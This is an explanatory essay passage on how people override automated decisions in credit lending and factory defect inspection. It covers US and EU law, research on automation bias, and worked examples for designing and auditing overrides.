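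A change in enforcement may matter more for overrides than the change in the law. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, but an officer who favors one group is unlikely to write that in the file. The Deposit Guaranty case rested on a statistical comparison of similar applicants. The CFPB, which supervises fair lending at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, may no longer pursue a case based only on that kind of evidence.

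Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The first was filed in May 2026. Its plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second on 29 October. The rule was still in force in early November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026). Even if a court strikes the rule down, lenders that followed it in good faith while it was in force may escape liability, because the Act protects reliance on official rules. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* discusses how far this protection might reach.

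### Reasons for a refusal

The 2026 amendments to Regulation B kept the duty to give reasons. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The official commentary says it is not enough to tell her that she failed to reach the required score.

The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgment. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the application fell into a grey band and an officer refused it, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. In a high-side override, the applicant passed the score, so the reasons must come from the officer's judgment. Refusing someone on a hunch is therefore a legal problem as well as a statistical one,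 because the officer must state the hunch as a specific and truthful reason.

These letters do little to expose unequal low-side overrides. A refused applicant in group B may read that her debts were too high. That may be true, but she won't learn from the letter that the officer made an exception for someone in group A with the same debts. Only the lender or an examiner can compare the two files.

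### Fair-lending tests inside lenders

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how American lenders test for discrimination. Every participant who worked at an institution covered by the fair-lending laws described a dedicated fair-lending unit. Participants said regulators' examinations drove this work far more than the risk of private lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

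The tests varied widely in quality. Many lenders removed one variable at a time and retrained the model to see whether the gap between groups shrank. A few built thousands of alternative models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. At one lender, staff often did not test ordinary models because they felt sure they could justify using them as standard practice. The fair-lending team could recommend a fairer model, but the business side decided whether to use it, and some firms accepted no loss of performance.

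The interviews covered models, and testing a model can't detect the gap between 20 and 8 because that gap arises after the model has finished. A lender could have an excellent model-testing program and still know nothing about its officers' exceptions. The sample also included no smaller lenders, and some participants may have described their employers' practices too favorably.

Except on mortgages, most lenders don't know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates make differences in overrides harder to detect. If the estimate put 20% of each group in the example into the wrong group, the lender would see about 18 exceptions in group A and 10 in group B. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so the lender might dismiss a real disparity.

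### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the power to override more directly. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. It does not list systems that only sort good circuit boards from bad ones as high-risk, so a factory using one does not owe its verification operators the duties that come with that classification.

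Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under Article 26, a lender that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

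Neither article sets a target for overrides or requires a person to review every application. A lender with a very low override rate could still comply if its officers were able and free to disagree with the software. But officers who need a manager's permission for every exception, or who lose pay for each one, have less authority in practice than the software allows them.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. For credit scoring, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

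### The SCHUFA judgment

European data protection law limits automated lending decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply, for instance, when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can generally ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

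On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign every refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency explained the method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it made no decisions because lenders decided for themselves whom to accept.

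The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On those facts, the score had largely determined the outcome before a bank employee looked at the application.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use her right to an explanation of automated decisions against SCHUFA. The bank could not explain the score to her, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

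Suppose a bank buys credit scores from an agency, and 300 applicants score too low. An officer reviews every file, approves 6 applicants and refuses 294. Although he makes the final choice each time, a low score leads to refusal in 98% of cases. The agency's calculation can still count as an automated decision because the bank relies so heavily on the score.

The 98% doesn't prove that the officer was careless, because a careful officer would also have refused almost all of these applicants if almost all of them would have defaulted. The Court gave no percentage at which a lender begins to draw strongly on a score, and national courts have to judge the facts. A bank would have a better argument if it could show that its officers considered other information and that what they found sometimes changed the result.

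The judgment is about an agency that passes its score to someone else. When a lender calculates its own score, the question is whether the lender's decision was solely automated. European data protection authorities hold that a person must have real influence on the result and the authority and competence to change it. Someone who routinely applies the score does not meet that standard.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

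One way to make human review more meaningful is to reserve it for cases in which the model's prediction is uncertain. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue that this can itself discriminate. They analyse the idea under British law, using a hypothetical consumer lender. They distinguish selective abstention, in which the system withholds uncertain predictions from the loan officer, from selective friction, in which it shows them with a yellow warning flag.

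They measure uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the estimated chance of default, then:

*H*(*p*) = −*p*·log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*)·log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and peaks at 1 when *p* is 50%. If a lender intervened whenever entropy was at least 0.7, it would treat every estimate between about 19% and 81% as uncertain.

The rule doesn't mention race or sex, but it can affect groups differently. Lenders have less data on groups they served badly in the past, so the model's estimates for those applicants are often less certain. The rule would therefore send more of them to an officer without a prediction. They would wait longer, and their results would depend more on which officer they got. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this procedural disadvantage can amount to unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even without considering refusals.

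The opposing argument is that these are the applicants a person can help most. A prediction may be uncertain because an applicant has little credit history, and an officer can ask about the rent she has always paid on time. Withholding the prediction may also help, since McLaughlin and Spiess found that people sometimes decide better without a recommendation. But if the uncertainty comes from events nobody can foresee, such as a future illness, the officer can't predict better than the model.

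Suppose the model is uncertain about 100 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another, and would be wrong in 30% of those uncertain cases. If officers review these cases using only the same thin files and are wrong in 40% of them, review adds 10 errors in the first group and 30 in the second. If they gather new facts and are wrong in only 20%, review removes 10 errors in the first group and 30 in the second. The quality of review matters more to the group with more uncertain cases, which also has three times as many delays either way.

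Entropy is a poor guide to which applications need a second look, because it peaks at a 50% chance of default and lenders don't normally set their limit there. At the earlier ten-to-one cost ratio, the lender should refuse anyone with a risk above about 9%. An applicant at exactly that limit is the hardest to decide, but her entropy is only 0.44, so the system would not flag her. It would flag an applicant with a 25% risk, which is so far above the limit that the lender should refuse her unless the officer learns something new.

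Sargeant and colleagues prefer selective friction on legal grounds, because everyone keeps the benefit of the prediction and the lender can more easily defend the measure as proportionate. They leave open whether the warnings lead to better decisions.

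## How to design and check overrides

A company that lets people overrule a machine has to decide which cases they see, when they see the machine's answer, how far they may depart from it and what they have to write down. Researchers have tested few of these choices on assembly lines or in banks, so much of the evidence comes from studies of students, recruiters and child-welfare workers.

### Which cases reach a person

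People who have to check every automated decision may stop looking closely if the machine is usually right. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and picked out the candidates with strong mathematical skills. The candidates' details came from an international skills survey, so he knew how skilled they were. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI after reading how accurate it was.

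| Help the recruiter received | Recruiter's decisions that were right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 seconds |
| AI that was right 75% of the time | about 75% | about 30 seconds |
| AI that was right 85% of the time | about 74% | about 19 seconds |
| AI that was always right | about 85% | about 19 seconds |

Recruiters clearly spent less time on each application with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, though they opened about as many parts of each one. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and a ten-point measure that included the recruiters' confidence gave only a borderline result. Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may sometimes get better results from a lower-quality AI.

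But recruiters with the 85% AI would have done about 11 points better by accepting every recommendation. They accepted about 74%, so they must have overruled a good deal of correct advice, and giving them a worse AI seems an indirect way to fix that. According to the instructions, the AI made its mistakes on close calls. A firm could let the AI decide the clear cases and give recruiters more time for the close ones, though the experiment did not test this.

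Factory workers also look less when a machine inspects for them. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a defect detector on a working line at Silverline, which makes extractor hoods. The detector was correct about 85% of the time, and operators looked at the part 82% less often during inspection. The paper treats this as a lighter visual workload, which is a benefit, but an operator who seldom looks at a part will also notice fewer of the detector's mistakes. Most of the detector's mistakes were false alarms on white hoods, so the plant could have operators concentrate on those hoods until engineers improve it.

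Sending only some cases to a person leaves the rest without a second look. If a lender refers only applicants who score between 600 and 680, an officer who knows something useful about an applicant with a score of 590 never sees her file. The lender can estimate how often this happens by also referring a small random sample of applicants from outside that range.

### Whether the person judges first

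People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. A statistical model given the same task was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants who saw the model's forecast first gave answers that differed from it by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for a group that did not see it.

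Seeing the forecast seems to have protected people from very large errors, because the model forecast better than they did. The same influence does harm when the model is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged imaginary defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect help affected their judgments.

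A lender can ask an officer to record a provisional decision before seeing the score. The Colombian credit committees that did this settled more cases themselves but hardly changed their decisions once they saw the score. The procedure therefore preserves an officer's mistakes as well as his independent knowledge.

Judging first is harder to arrange at a verification station. The operator knows that the machine has flagged every board in front of him, so hiding the details of the flag doesn't make his opinion independent. The plant would have to mix in boards that the machine had passed. The operator would also have to search the whole board without a highlight, and the Siemens experiment suggests that workers benefit from knowing where to look. If the search took five extra seconds for each of the 348 flags in the earlier example, it would add 29 minutes. A plant could have the operator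 judge first on one flag in 20 and use the results to see how much he depends on the machine.

### How to show uncertainty

An inspection machine can report only "defect" or "no defect", or it can add grades for less certain results. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared the two designs in a simulated subway security check. Eighteen graduate students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-rays of bags. The two-level alarm displayed "danger" or "safe". The graded alarm added "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain results.

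Each student worked with a machine that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and judged 100 pictures with each type of alarm. Thirty in every 100 pictures contained a forbidden item. The settings give each message this meaning:

| Message | Pictures per 100, 70% machine | Share with a forbidden item | Pictures per 100, 90% machine | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 13 | 69% | 27 | 89% |
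| Warning | 29 | 41% | 7 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 35 | 20% | 9 | 22% |
| Safe | 23 | 9% | 57 | 2% |

Zhou measured sensitivity, the distance *D* between good and bad cases in the earlier threshold example. The 90% machine had a sensitivity of 2.56 on its own. Students using it reached about 2.8 with the two-level alarm, but the same students scored 1.87 with the graded alarm, which was worse than the machine alone. If both kinds of error were equally common, about 90%, 92% and 83% of decisions would be right, respectively.

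The difference between the alarms was not statistically significant with the 70% and 80% machines. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable machines, partly because students in the 70% group said they wanted more information, but the measured performance doesn't establish that they would benefit. Only six students used each machine, so one or two unusual people could have changed an average considerably. Zhou also excluded a participant who had done worse than the machine.

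A student who treated the graded alarm's "warning" as "danger" and its "possible safe" as "safe" would have had the same advice as the two-level alarm gave. The extra grades must therefore have done harm through the way students used them, perhaps by encouraging them to doubt a machine that was nearly always right.

The words "danger" and "warning" can also mislead when defects are rare. If only one bag in 200 contained a forbidden item, the same 90% machine would be right about 9% of the time when it displayed "danger" and less than 1% of the time when it displayed "warning". A factory with a similar defect rate could instead tell the operator how many earlier flags of the same kind were correct. Someone would have to check a sample of those flags independently and update the figure whenever the product or the machine changed.

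Zhou included a third design that hid every picture the machine classified as safe, which is how most verification stations work. Students found this design unacceptable with the 70% machine, which would hide 9 of every 30 forbidden items. Students with the 90% machine gave the design their highest trust ratings, although it would still hide 3 of every 30. Most differences in the ratings could be due to chance.

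### How far a person may depart from the machine

Giving people a little control can make them much more willing to use an imperfect model. Dietvorst and colleagues let participants choose between their own forecasts and the model's, and varied how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose it:

| Changes allowed | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
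|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles per forecast | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles per forecast | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles per forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

In the second experiment, people wanted some control but hardly cared how much. A third experiment compared limited with unlimited changes. After a first round, participants learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for the next ten forecasts. Those who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, and those who chose to adjust it freely were off by 20.3. These two groups may have differed in other ways because participants chose their own method, but participants randomly offered limited adjustment also did better than those offered free adjustment.

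In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same model and asked 292 students to predict other people's mathematics results with advice from an algorithm or another person. The two sources gave nearly identical advice, and students chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When students could adjust the advice, that share rose by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate.

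Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* reports that the students also adjusted recommendations with large errors less often than those with small errors, and by less when they did. It adds that this result may depend on people's expertise and whether they can make sense of the data behind the advice. A limit on adjustments would have reduced the damage from bad changes, but it would not have helped the students notice large errors, and it would have prevented anyone who did notice them from correcting them fully.

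A lender could apply the idea by letting officers add up to 15 points to a score. With a cut-off of 640, an officer could approve an applicant with 628 points but not one with 610. If the applicant with 610 has someone else's bankruptcy on her file, the best remedy is to correct the record and recalculate the score, which doesn't rely on the officer's judgment.

Inspection has no equivalent, because an operator can only accept or dismiss a flag. Capping dismissals would also make little sense on a line where 86% of flags are false.

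### Who must approve an override

Requiring a supervisor's approval is meant to stop careless overrides. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) shows that people may still overrule a machine under such a rule. It studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

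A technical fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

The workers also noticed scores that were too low. Among reports shown with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The agency accepted the family for services after more than half of the investigations in the first group and 15% of those in the second, so the workers were evidently responding to a real difference between the groups.

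"Wrong" here means the tool miscalculated a score, not that someone made a wrong decision about a child. The workers overruled 34% of the mandatory labels. Unless about 40% of the labels were mistakes, most of those overrides went against a correctly calculated label. The overrides may still have been good decisions, because the score covers only part of what workers have to consider.

The paper suggests that the workers succeeded because they could still consult the call and the original records, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might not do as well. The study can't isolate the effect of the approval rule, because the county introduced it together with the score. Investigations of reports that deserved the label rose from 58% to 71%, and either change could have contributed.

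Requiring approval can deter good overrides even when supervisors grant it freely. An officer who expects awkward questions may let a bad refusal stand, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts. A lender could limit the requirement to large loans and to high-side overrides, whose mistakes would otherwise stay hidden. The supervisor also needs to see the evidence, since a second signature on the same thin file adds little but delay.

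### What reason the person records

A reason code is a short label that a person picks from a list when overriding a decision. It lets the company separate overrides based on new facts from those based on instinct. A lender might list "debt already repaid", "income missing from file" and "officer's judgment", and require a document for the first two.

Suppose officers approve 90 applicants below the cut-off in a year, and the reason codes show that 60 approvals rested on documents and 30 on judgment alone. If 3 of the 60 default (5%) and 4 of the 30 (13%), the lender has reason to look harder at the second group, although the numbers are too small to prove that judgment alone does worse. Without the codes, the lender would know only that 7 of the 90 defaulted (8%).

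In a factory, engineers can use the codes to see which false alarms to fix. If 120 of a day's dismissals are for reflections from one connector, an engineer can change the lighting or the limit for that part. The list of codes should separate "harmless mark" from "nothing visible", because an operator who sees nothing may have missed the defect.

*A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) proposes marking people's corrections on a timeline together with anomalies the system has detected. Engineers could then see whether overrides cluster after a change of material or at a particular hour. The proposal draws on two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers, but the researchers have not yet measured its effects.

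Recording a reason takes time, and a tired operator will soon start picking the first code on the list. At five seconds each, entering codes for about 300 dismissals would take 25 minutes. A plant can ask for a reason on a random tenth of dismissals and still find the common causes. A lender has far fewer overrides and should record a reason for every one, partly because it may have to show that it treated similar applicants alike.

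### How people learn what happened

A plant can send verification operators pictures of boards that failed a later test after the operators dismissed the machine's warning, along with the number of good boards the machine correctly passed. This can give operators a fairer view of the machine and of their own work, but no factory trial among the studies here measured whether it improves their overrides.

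The third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. After participants had seen the size of their errors, more than 80% in every group still chose to use the model in some form. About 30% of those who had been able to adjust it chose to use it unchanged in the next round, compared with 12% of those who had not. However, those who could not adjust it had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not been reminded how poor their own might be.

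One loan officer may make too few overrides to learn much from defaults on the loans he approved that way. Lenders can pool the results across officers by reason code and show each officer the figures. They should also report the overrides that went well, or officers will hear only about defaults and become more reluctant to approve anyone below the cut-off.

Companies can also use the results to improve the model. Oppermann and colleagues suggest that disagreements between people and the model should affect how uncertain the model appears in similar cases. The plant should first check a sample of those disagreements by another method, because some will be the operators' mistakes.

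### Who may change a threshold

An operator should be able to propose a looser limit, but someone responsible for escaped defects should approve it, because the operator faces few of the consequences of the defects that the machine then misses. No experiment compares this arrangement with the alternatives, so the recommendation is based on the inspection failures described earlier and on reasoning about incentives.

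The person who approves the change can test it first on stored measurements of known defects, using the old limit and the new one. If the new limit would miss an additional 3% of defects, a test on 100 typical ones has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one of them:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A test on two different sets of boards would need nearly 600 defects in each set to detect the same change reliably. Using the same defects twice removes the differences between boards and leaves only the effect of the limit.

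The record of the change should give the old and new values, the reason, the names of the people involved and an expiry date, so that a temporary allowance for one supplier's parts can't become permanent without anyone noticing. This procedure slows the response when a new batch of components causes hundreds of false alarms during a night shift. The plant could let a shift engineer loosen the limit for a few hours, as long as the limit returns to its old value automatically and someone later tests the boards made while it was loosened.

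A lender also needs a dated record of its cut-off. Lowering the cut-off can reduce overrides, and without the record, someone could mistake that fall for greater restraint by the lender's officers.

### An audit of the verification queue

A factory can measure an operator's overrides by slipping boards of known condition into his queue. The machine has flagged every board in that queue, so the flag is correct on a known defect and wrong on a known good board. In the break-even formula, *c* is the share of known defects he dismisses, and *w* is the share of known good boards he dismisses.

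1. Collect boards whose condition a laboratory has established with X-rays, electrical tests or another method that doesn't depend on an operator's verdict.
2. Run them through the inspection machine and keep 200 defective and 200 good boards that it flags.
3. Add ten of each to the queue every day for 20 working days, at random times and with ordinary serial numbers. Block them from leaving the factory.
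4. Count how many of each kind the operator dismisses.

On a line with 348 flags a day, the test boards would raise the share of real defects in the queue from 14% to 16%, a change the operator is unlikely to notice. If the operator works only from images, the plant can insert stored images instead of boards.

Suppose he dismisses 12 of the 200 known defects and 184 of the 200 known good boards. With *x* as the observed share and *n* as the number of boards, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for each share:

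(*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Test boards | Dismissed | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known defects | 12 of 200 | *c* = 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Known good boards | 184 of 200 | *w* = 92% | 87.4% to 95.0% |

By these estimates, with the 49 real flags and 299 false alarms in the earlier example, he lets through about 3 defective boards a day and rescues about 275 good ones. If an escape costs 50 times as much as a wrong rejection, his overrides save money as long as he dismisses less than about 11% of the real flags. The whole interval for *c* is below 11%, so the plant can be fairly confident that they do.

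A smaller audit might be inconclusive. If he dismissed 3 of 50 known defects, the estimate would still be 6%, but the interval would run from about 2% to 16%. The same problem arises if four operators share the 200 defects, because each judges only about 50. The plant could then report the group's dismissal rate but not rank the operators.

The choice of defects matters as much as their number. If the plant collects only defects that operators have already caught, it leaves out the kind they miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) used a similar method with 36 programmers, who supervised AI agents on tasks with hidden defects, obvious defects or none. The programmers resolved the hidden defects in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, so results from one session may not predict results in the next. More skilled programmers tended to do better, but experience with AI agents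 made no detectable difference. A plant probably can't assume that an operator who has used the machine for years is good at catching defects.

To measure how many defects the machine fails to flag, the plant still has to run known defects through it. Checking random passed boards would be slow, because in the example only about one in 9,650 is defective. The plant would need to check about 29,000 boards to have a 95% chance of finding even one defect.

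### Checking a lender's overrides

A lender can't insert a test applicant whose outcome is already known, so it has to compare groups of borrowers. It is easiest to compare low-side overrides with loans just above the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 640, and officers approve 90 of the 1,000 applicants who score between 620 and 639 in a year. Seven of those 90 default (7.8%), compared with 24 of the 300 borrowers who scored between 640 and 659 (8%).

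The overridden loans seem to have done about as well as loans the lender normally accepts, but there are only 90 of them, so the 95% interval for their default rate runs from about 4% to 15%. The lender should also compare loans of similar size, length and age, because officers may have offered the 90 borrowers smaller loans, and recent loans have had less time to default.

Even a perfect match between the two groups would not show whether the officers were skilled at choosing applicants. They may have picked the 90 safest applicants from a risky group, or everyone between 620 and 639 may be about as safe as the borrowers above 640. In the second case, the officers showed no skill and the cut-off is too high. The comparison also leaves out high-side overrides.

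To tell these explanations apart, the lender could approve a random 100 of the 910 applicants whom its officers refused. Suppose 16 of them default. The lender can then estimate that about 764 of the 910 would have repaid and 146 would have defaulted. Adding the 83 good and 7 bad loans among the overrides gives both missing shares for this band of scores:

*w* = 83 / (83 + 764) ≈ 10%

*c* = 7 / (7 + 146) ≈ 5%

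The officers overrode the score for about 10% of the applicants who would have repaid and 5% of those who would have defaulted, which suggests they can tell the two apart to some extent. But in samples this small, the difference between default rates of 7.8% and 16% could be due to chance. If each group had twice as many loans and the same default rates, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The experiment would be expensive. If a default costs ten times what a good loan earns, the 84 good loans bring in 84 units and the 16 defaults lose 160, so the lender pays 76 units for the information. The officers' own 90 approvals earn the lender 13 units. Smaller loans would reduce the loss, but people may repay a small loan and still fail to repay a large one.

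A default can also leave the borrower with debts and a damaged credit record. The lender should therefore exclude suspected fraud and applicants who clearly can't afford the repayments from the test, and apply the results only to the kinds of people it included. It could run a similar test on high-side overrides by approving a small random sample of the applicants whom officers wanted to refuse despite a passing score. These applicants met the lender's usual standard, so the test may cost less than lending below the cut-off, unless the officers were right about them.
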